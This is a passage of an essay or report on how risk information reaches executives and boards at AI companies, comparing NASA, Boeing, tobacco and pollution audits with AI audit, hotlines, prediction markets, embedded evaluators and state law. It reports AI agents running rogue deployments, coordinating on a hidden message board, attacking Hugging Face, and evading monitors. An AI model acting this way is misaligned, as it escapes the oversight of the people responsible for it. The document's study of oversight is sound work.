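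Directors can meet that legal standard and still overlook something important, so the ruling doesn't show that the reports were good. In 2023, for example, managers told the board that employees were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that efforts to stop this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. A more curious director might have asked what else was missing from the factory's records. But no summary could have mentioned the removal of the four bolts, because nobody had recorded it. Reports to a board committee at an AI company would likewise omit any test that nobody logged.

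### Four ways to control information about risk

NASA and Boeing lost much of their information without anyone clearly intending it. Companies can also control information on purpose. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) identifies four ways of doing so, based on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. Court and regulatory records contain examples of each.

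- *What the company studies.* In a 2006 ruling against Philip Morris and other tobacco companies, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had informally agreed not to do biological research on smoking in their own laboratories, though some secretly did.
- *Who sees the results.* In 2004, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the chemical company DuPont of withholding evidence from 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont settled the following year without admitting liability.
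- *How credible the results look.* In a trial published in 2000, patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx had four to five times as many heart attacks as those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. In 2001, the Food and Drug Administration warned the company that this was unproven and that its marketing played down the danger.
- *Whether the company acknowledges the risk.* In 1963, the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including his, told Congress that they did not believe it was.

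The tobacco examples support the view that executives may be well informed, since senior people controlled what others learned. Better internal reporting would not have fixed that. Ezell and Bucknall also consider outside scrutiny, including independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

The four categories also describe cases where nobody meant to deceive. Ham affected what NASA studied by stopping the search for images, and the slide about the foam made weak evidence look credible. An investigator can therefore use the categories to find where information was lost or distorted, but needs other evidence to establish why.

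### How well the comparison fits AI

NASA's engineers had a clear standard for the O-rings, which were not supposed to erode. AI companies train their models and then find out what they can do, so an engineer often can't point to a design rule that a surprising result has broken. This makes normalisation harder to spot. A company could partly correct for it by writing down, before a test, which results would be unacceptable, but the people who wrote the rule could still weaken it later. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman found that NASA had stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure and counted only a blade that had broken completely, so that no engine had failed under the new definition.

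An AI company can often repeat a test overnight with better tools or more attempts, whereas NASA could not launch Challenger a hundred times at different temperatures. An AI executive who doubts a result can therefore easily get more evidence, provided the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

Launches also needed officials' approval at a fixed moment. A rule that worked for launches, such as requiring every engineer to state objections before final approval, would miss dangers that appear while an AI company's staff are already using a model internally.

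Investigators of AI incidents may also have much less evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI companies develop their models so opaquely that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to check their safety claims. Outsiders currently know more about the Boeing board's discussions in December 2018 than about recent board discussions at most AI companies.

### The bias of studying only disasters

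Accident inquiries have the same weakness as the press reports of ignored warnings at OpenAI. Investigators start with a disaster and look back for warnings, and they may overlook similar warnings that no disaster followed. For example, foam came loose on most space shuttle missions, so foam loss alone was a poor predictor of disaster, even though it destroyed Columbia.

Feynman partly avoided this bias by also examining parts of Challenger that had worked. The main engines performed perfectly on the last flight, but he found that NASA had gradually relaxed its standards for them much as it had for the boosters. The engines never destroyed a shuttle in the 25 years that followed. Falling standards can therefore be dangerous without leading to an accident, and an inquiry that examines only the part that failed will overstate the link between falling standards and accidents.

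By contrast, a separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a customer would, took an openly adversarial attitude to the developers, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. Feynman saw no decline in standards there, although the programmers worked for the same agency and under the same launch schedule. This is only one comparison, and software is easier to retest than a booster, but it suggests that pressure from the top does not always corrupt the information and that who does the testing may matter a great deal.

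## Studies of reforms inside organisations

NASA gave independent testers the job of finding errors in the shuttle's software, and they kept their standards while others let theirs slip. Many organisations have tried to build similar independence into how bad news reaches executives. Researchers have studied most of these reforms outside AI, and they can more easily measure whether people speak up than whether a disaster has become less likely.

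### Internal auditors who report to the board

An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of the chief executive. Schuett distinguishes it from product teams, which manage the risks of what they build, and from risk and compliance staff, who help and challenge those teams. Because auditors do neither job, they can judge both. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust what the chief risk officer reports about the size of a risk.

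An auditor at the invented company could have asked why the team tested only office networks, sat in on the argument about what 21 out of 40 meant, and compared the final slide with the logs. Audits can therefore catch failures of both detection and transmission. They help with a failure to act only if the board is willing to overrule the chief executive.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These are mostly correlations from ordinary companies, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. One of the studies found that audits were associated with a decline in perceived risk, which could mean the danger had shrunk or only that managers felt reassured.

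Schuett also describes three limits:

- Audits add friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by more weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could also have been in the company's interest.
- Senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence, whatever the organisation chart looks like.
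- The benefits depend on individuals, and few people know both AI and auditing.

Capture is the most worrying problem for a board, because directors who trust captured auditors may ask fewer questions than directors who have no auditors.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favour a head of audit who works for the company and brings in outside specialists when needed. The company can then keep its most sensitive material in-house while outsiders add expertise and credibility. Gomez and colleagues also recommend that staff who move into audit from a technical team should not immediately audit controls they helped to design.

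The auditors also need evidence beyond policies and organisation charts. Before the credit agency Equifax lost customer data in 2017, it had risk registers and incident procedures, but it had not fixed known flaws in its software. Gomez and colleagues conclude that auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow the procedures, and logs to check the technical claims. At OpenAI, an auditor who interviewed the on-call staff in late June 2026 might have heard about the agents' message board, which they would not have learned about from the monitoring policy alone.

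Speed is a harder problem, because companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. Three models could therefore appear between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. Unless OpenAI had delayed the release, auditors working at their usual pace could have checked the process that produced the reports on Astra, but not the reports themselves.

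No frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett looked at public information in 2024, and Gomez and colleagues named none in December 2025. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, presumably have internal auditors. But neither paper identifies a team that audits how a company manages catastrophic AI risk. A company may have set one up since, or have one it has not announced. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, puts some pressure on them to set up such a team. It requires them to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them decide who does the assessment.

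### Hotlines

Auditors have to look for problems, whereas a hotline lets employees report them, anonymously if they wish, to someone outside their chain of command. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires listed companies in the United States to have a hotline.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 companies. Companies that received more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in settlements and fines. Stubben and Welch's 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending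 lawsuits the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

The hotlines may not have caused these differences. Having managers who listen may lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. In the earlier version, companies with weaker governance and those with more signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less, which fits that explanation. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a large number of reports as bad news.

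NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotlines and supplied the data for Stubben and Welch's study, describes compliance officers whose executives had set a "goal" of zero reports. A company can easily reach zero by not telling employees that the hotline exists. In a 2014 survey that NAVEX cites, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. According to Stubben and Welch, managers may also see a hotline as a liability because it creates written records that a court could demand.

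More than half of the reports (54.9%) were about personnel matters such as harassment. Only 0.7%, or about 14 per company over the whole period, were about accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the hotlines. Warnings about AI evaluations might be just as rare, and whoever reads the hotline reports would have to recognise their importance among hundreds of complaints about managers.

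Hotlines are also better suited to reporting misconduct than to raising doubts. An engineer who thinks a test was too easy has not seen anyone break a rule, so may not think of using the hotline. If only three people have read the test logs, it would be easy to guess who sent an anonymous report about the logs. A hotline can still fix a transmission failure when a particular manager is blocking the information. It would have done little for the two OpenAI employees whose emails about monitoring had already reached top executives, unless its reports went to the board.

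### Speak-up training in cockpits and hospitals

In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not made the captain understand how urgent the shortage was. Investigators recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be more assertive.

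Airlines developed this into crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge each other. Under one common technique, the two-challenge rule, a co-pilot who sees a danger raises it, and raises it again if the captain does not respond. If the captain still does not respond, the co-pilot takes control.

Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training for aircrews in *Team Training in the Skies*. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and often behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish that it had made flying safer. Crashes are so rare that even a large improvement would be hard to detect, and AI companies face the same problem in measuring whether a reform makes catastrophes less likely.

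Julia Neily and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 American veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet done so. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others. However, the hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from people speaking up.

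*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Daniel Raemer and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised experiment with less encouraging results. Seventy-one practising anaesthetists took a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took it beforehand did not speak up significantly more than those who took it afterwards. Uncertainty about whether there was a problem was among the obstacles participants mentioned most often. A longer course might have worked better, but confidence training can't resolve that uncertainty.

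Getting a warning to the top would be harder at an AI company than in a cockpit. A co-pilot and captain can look at the same fuel gauge, while an engineer and a chief executive may be four layers apart and disagree about what a test score means. Training might get a worried engineer to tell their own manager, but that is only the first step in passing the warning up. If the manager ignores two warnings, the engineer also needs a power like the co-pilot's to take the controls. OpenAI's new escalation rules, for example, let staff pause a test. Training only the junior staff can make things worse, because those who speak up and are rebuffed will probably not try again.

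### Assigned dissent

When everyone in a meeting agrees too quickly, the chair can ask someone to play devil's advocate and argue against the plan. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Charles Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing ordinary expert advice.

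David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* that groups using a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but were less happy with how they had worked and less willing to accept the decision. Executives who have to work together for years may quietly drop a practice that makes meetings less pleasant.

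Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a genuine dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate role. The genuine dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of them. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), 201 employees and managers made a business decision in groups of three. Groups whose members all agreed at the start tended to look for information that supported their choice. Including someone who really disagreed reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

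This is probably because colleagues know the advocate is playing a role. They can answer the objections without doubting their own view, and may leave the meeting more confident because they have "heard the other side".

In the invented company, two of the six people who reviewed the cyber test disagreed with its conclusion. Sending one of them to the chief executive's briefing would prevent a transmission failure, and would probably do more good than asking a colleague who agreed with the conclusion to argue against it. An assigned critic is more useful when nobody disagrees, for instance because the company has hired only people who think the risk is low. The critic might then think of a danger that no one has tested for.

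Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team comes close to assigned dissent. Schuett notes that it has an explicit mandate to show by experiment how the company's alignment strategies could fail. Testing by experiment avoids much of the problem with devil's advocates, because a failed safeguard is evidence regardless of what the tester believes. But executives still choose what the team may examine and whether to act on its findings.

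### Prediction markets among employees

Most reforms try to get a warning through the hierarchy, but a prediction market bypasses it. Employees trade contracts on questions such as "Will this product launch by 30 June?" Each contract pays 1 if the answer is yes and nothing if not, so a price of 0.35 suggests that traders put the chance at about 35%. An employee who thinks the launch is less likely than that can sell, which lowers the price, without persuading a manager. Google's first market used play money that was converted into raffle tickets, with about $10,000 in prizes each quarter.

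In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) compared prediction markets with expert forecasts at Google, Ford and a basic materials company they call Firm X. The markets were more accurate at all three. The largest improvement was at Ford, where the markets' forecasts of weekly sales for six models had a mean squared error 25% lower than the experts' forecasts. That corresponds to a typical error about 13% smaller, and chance could plausibly explain it, since their 2013 draft gives a p-value of 0.104. But Ford's experts were strong competition, because the company relied on their forecasts to plan production. At the other two companies, the markets only had to beat estimates that experts made when setting up the questions.

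Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would meet their deadlines. According to the draft, members of a project team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success, perhaps to impress management or because they believed the project would succeed. Experienced engineers elsewhere in the company tended to bet against success and made money. Other employees can't correct a project manager's status report in this way.

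Other influences on Google's internal prediction markets were harder to correct. New employees were more optimistic than their colleagues. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the estimated probability of good outcomes rose by 3 or 4 percentage points for about a day. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so a hundred traders may supply far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. But the markets' biases shrank over time as traders gained experience and the less skilled ones dropped out.

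At least one Google executive acted on a price in the company's internal prediction market. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior leader for a new project, and traders thought it was unlikely to succeed in the next quarter. The executive joked to the whole company about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then changed the hiring plan and the kind of candidate they were looking for. Google filled the post that quarter.

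Such successes did not make managers want a market. Dan Schwarz started Google's second prediction market in 2020, after failing to win support for one at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a Waymo vice-president who agreed that forecasts of safety measures would help the company's divisions share information, but objected that his division was trying to restrict it. Managers who forecast Google's need for data centres mostly accepted that a market would be more accurate, but accuracy was not their top priority, because hundreds of people used the existing forecasts and needed to be able to explain and adjust them.

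Google also missed the market's best chance to inform its executives. In 2022, Schwarz ran a forecasting contest on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The contest asked about Google's models and products, but executives would have wanted to know about Microsoft's and OpenAI's. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, employees close to Google's own language models were much less surprised than its management, but nobody had written a question that would have collected what they knew. In 2024, an Anthropic employee announced that the company had started its own internal market with a "focus on decision-makers". Schwarz thought it was too early to judge that market.

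Prediction markets are poorly suited to forecasting catastrophic risk directly. Traders could not collect winnings if the world ended, and a market's record on sales figures is weak evidence of its accuracy on events with a probability of one in a thousand. A company would do better to ask about a more immediate event, such as "Will any tester get this model above 60% on our network test within 90 days?" If a slide describes the model as "below threshold" but traders put the chance at 35%, the chief executive has a reason to ask for the test logs.

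Such a market could prevent a transmission failure, and might also prevent a detection failure if several teams each knew part of the problem. But it needs traders who have seen some of the evidence, and AI companies restrict access to their most dangerous findings. Google had to exclude some projects from its market for the same reason. Raffle tickets are a small reward for correctly predicting bad news, and employees with a lot of equity may also share the optimism of Google's traders.

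### A one-page briefing, written twice

An easier reform is to change what the chief executive's briefing contains. Here is a bad version of the briefing for the invented company, whose warning level was 60% of the tasks, or 24 out of 40.

> *Illustration with an invented company and model*
>
> **Cyber risk of the new model**
>
> The team has finished extensive testing of the model's cyber capabilities. It solved 9 of 40 tasks in our standard evaluation, well below the warning level. Some uncertainty remains, as with any frontier model, and people expressed a range of views in discussion. We will continue to monitor this closely. The team is comfortable with launching on Thursday.

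The author could defend almost every sentence. The model did solve 9 of 40 tasks in the weaker run, and "a range of views" technically covers two reviewers wanting to stop the launch. Only the last sentence is plainly misleading, because a third of the team is not comfortable at all.

The phrase "some residual uncertainty" could mean almost anything. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, described this problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, he and his colleagues had agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they'd had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If people who agreed on a phrase for their own report can differ that much about what it means, an executive reading the report is unlikely to interpret it correctly.

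A better version would give the probability and say what it rests on.

> *This example briefing is about an invented company and model.* The decision is whether to launch on Thursday. The model is probably below our cyber warning level, but we are not confident. We put the chance that it is above the level at about 35%, and reasonable estimates run from 15% to 60%. With good tools and ten attempts per task, the model broke into 21 of 40 simulated office networks, and the warning level is 24. In four of the 19 failures, it had found a way in when our server crashed. An earlier score of 9 is not a useful comparison, because we gave the model only one attempt per task. We have not tested it on industrial controllers, such as those in water plants, or on networks with people defending them, and no outside team has tested it. Two of our six reviewers would delay the launch. They argue that the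 model had done the hardest part of the four interrupted tasks, and that a real attacker would allow it more than ten attempts. One of them will be at the briefing. We recommend waiting two days so that we can rerun the four interrupted tasks. If the model solves three or more, it reaches the warning level and we would advise against launching with the current safeguards. If it solves none, the chance that it is above the level falls to about 15%, but we would still know nothing about how it performs on industrial controllers.

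The range comes mostly from the four interrupted tasks, because the chance that the model's true success rate is above 60% depends on how many of them it would have solved. This calculation assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, and that the 40 tasks are a fair sample of office networks.

| Interrupted tasks it would have solved | Score out of 40 | Chance that its true rate is above 60% |
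|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16% |
| Two | 23 | 36% |
| All four | 25 | 61% |

A detail that the first version left out therefore changes the answer from "probably not" to "probably". The company can also settle this detail in two days, which an executive could not have guessed from the phrase "some residual uncertainty".

The 35% is the chance that the model exceeds a threshold the company set itself, on one kind of network, but it is still easy to misread as the chance of a catastrophe. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption, and a team with experience of similar models might choose a different one.

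Staff may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving members of the public a numerical range reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. Executives may react differently, particularly a few days before a launch.

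A better briefing page mainly prevents transmission failures, and only if the author fills it in honestly. If a company requires a section on dissent, someone under pressure can fill it with an objection that is easy to dismiss. Listing the tests not run can expose a possible detection failure, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A chief executive who understands the whole page can still decide to launch. The page would then be a record that they knew the risks, which might make some executives more careful and lead others to ask for briefings by phone to avoid a written record.

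## Outside evaluators, auditors and whistleblower rules

Almost everyone who would write or check that one-page briefing works for the chief executive. An outside evaluator doesn't, and may be able to repeat a test, question staff and publish what the company would have left out. Executives can then learn about a danger from the evaluator, or from a director or regulator who has read the report. Managers inside the company also have less reason to hide a result that an outsider is about to find. But outsiders can have reasons to soften bad news too, particularly if the company chooses and pays them.

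### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep outside auditors honest comes from a randomised trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably never took them. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulate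 matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%.

The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. An auditor who falsified ten readings would have had only about an 11% chance of escaping every check, if the checks were independent.
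- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. This suggests that the improvement came from the new system rather than from better auditors.

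The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs. Honest audits put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues presume that the plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. If so, the owners may have already known about the pollution and cut it only when the regulator was going to find out. Some owners could also have learned from the honest readings, since auditors sent their reports to both the plant and the regulator. An outside evaluator might therefore change what an AI executive does without telling the executive anything new, which makes outside evaluation one of the few reforms that could help when executives know about a risk but fail to act.

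The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. There are also good reasons not to expect the same results at AI companies. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable answer, but METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. Gujarat had hundreds of plants to audit, while an evaluator who offends one frontier AI company may lose a large part of the available work. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, whereas in most places an AI company can turn an evaluator away.

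### Testers who need the company's permission

AI companies have used outside testers for several years. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined areas including hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised the policy, OpenAI pays testers in money or subsidised computing, never makes payment depend on the result, and reviews drafts only to remove confidential or risky material.

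The exception for confidential information can be broad. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar a testing firm from publishing such information without the AI company's consent. The details that the company considers trade secrets may be the ones readers need to judge a model's risk.

A contracted tester usually reports to the staff who arranged the test. The result may then reach executives through the same layers of management as an internal result would, and somebody at any layer could shorten or soften it.

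In early 2026, METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report covering all four that did not require their approval.

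The public report concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make such deployments very hard to shut down, but expected them to be able to within months. The assessment period ended in mid-March, almost four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The report's warning was general, like the one in the two OpenAI employees' emails, so executives who read it would not have learned about any particular message board.

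METR was unusually open about its compromises. Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies, and a similar concern could lead an employee to leave an awkward finding out of a slide. METR stands by its conclusions.

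Outsiders can also test the reporting system itself. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An executive who sees few alerts needs to know about such weaknesses, because a monitor that agents can evade will also produce few alerts.

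### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Such an evaluator could follow a model through training and ask staff about decisions as they make them, which a tester with a few days' access to a nearly finished model can't do.

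Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. Of all the arrangements so far, this one looks most like the old system in Gujarat. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

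The right to publish was contentious. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

By 15 October, Anthropic had given a team from METR access that *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls employee-like. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms. OpenAI announced its own programme, with four organisations, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detailed public terms are Apollo Research's, published in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*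 (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Staff conversations on Slack, the company's messaging system |
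| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

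Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

The restriction on conversations could matter a great deal. In the Hugging Face case, the people who knew about the agents' message board were on-call staff and members of one internal team. At Anthropic, such a person could tell METR over lunch, but at OpenAI, Apollo would have to involve the company first unless it had already approved that person. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a HeadTopics repost of an NPR story, includes OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

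OpenAI's other three assessors also have limited tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who can use its findings to fix problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

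OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had broken rules on handling sensitive company information, and the company disputed Balesni's claim that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them. But employees who believe Balesni will be careful about what they tell Apollo's team, even when the contract allows them to share it.

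Public reports give directors a source that does not depend on the chief executive's summary. But Boeing's directors had a newspaper's account of the 737 MAX and still accepted the chief executive's assurance that the account was wrong. It would be more reliable for the evaluator to present the unredacted findings to a board committee, with time for questions and no managers in the room.

### What whistleblowers and companies must report

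California has gone furthest in requiring companies to pass employees' warnings to directors. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The act's whistleblower sections protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the problem.

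The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

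The engineer in the invented company who got 21 out of 40 could use this channel to report the result, bypassing the slide and the ten-minute briefing. But a score below the warning level might not be evidence of a specific and substantial danger. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company had published the 9 and withheld the 21, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A product engineer who saw the model do something alarming would probably not count as a protected employee under these sections. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader, since its ban on retaliation applies to all the company's personnel.

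Quarterly reporting can also be too slow. Astra went from first warning to release in less than a month, so a report that an employee filed at the start could have reached directors two months after the launch if the company had waited for the quarterly deadline.

SB 53 also lets companies set much of the standard they must meet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the act basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. His group claimed in February that OpenAI had broken even that rule by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The dispute was over whether the model was autonomous enough to need them. An employee deciding whether to report a violation would have had to judge the same question in less time and at greater personal risk.

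California's act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. LawAI, a research organisation on AI law, considers it far from clear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have triggered these duties. California's definition mostly requires death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack hurt nobody and began in a hacking test. Companies may therefore have no duty to report the kind of near miss that their executives most need to hear about.

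Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028. CIO Dive reported in May 2026, before the governor signed the bill, that it would introduce third-party audits on model safety. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, Gujarat's experience suggests that the state should have someone else repeat a sample of the auditors' work. Gujarat's auditors falsified their reports even though they were rotated and could lose their certificates.

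The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a five-day limit for serious cyberattacks. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit the code's wording better than California's, but the reporting duty may not have applied because the main model involved was never meant for sale.

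European whistleblower law has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff, and it requires companies to give whoever made the report feedback within three months. Unlike California's law, it does not require companies to send each report to their directors.

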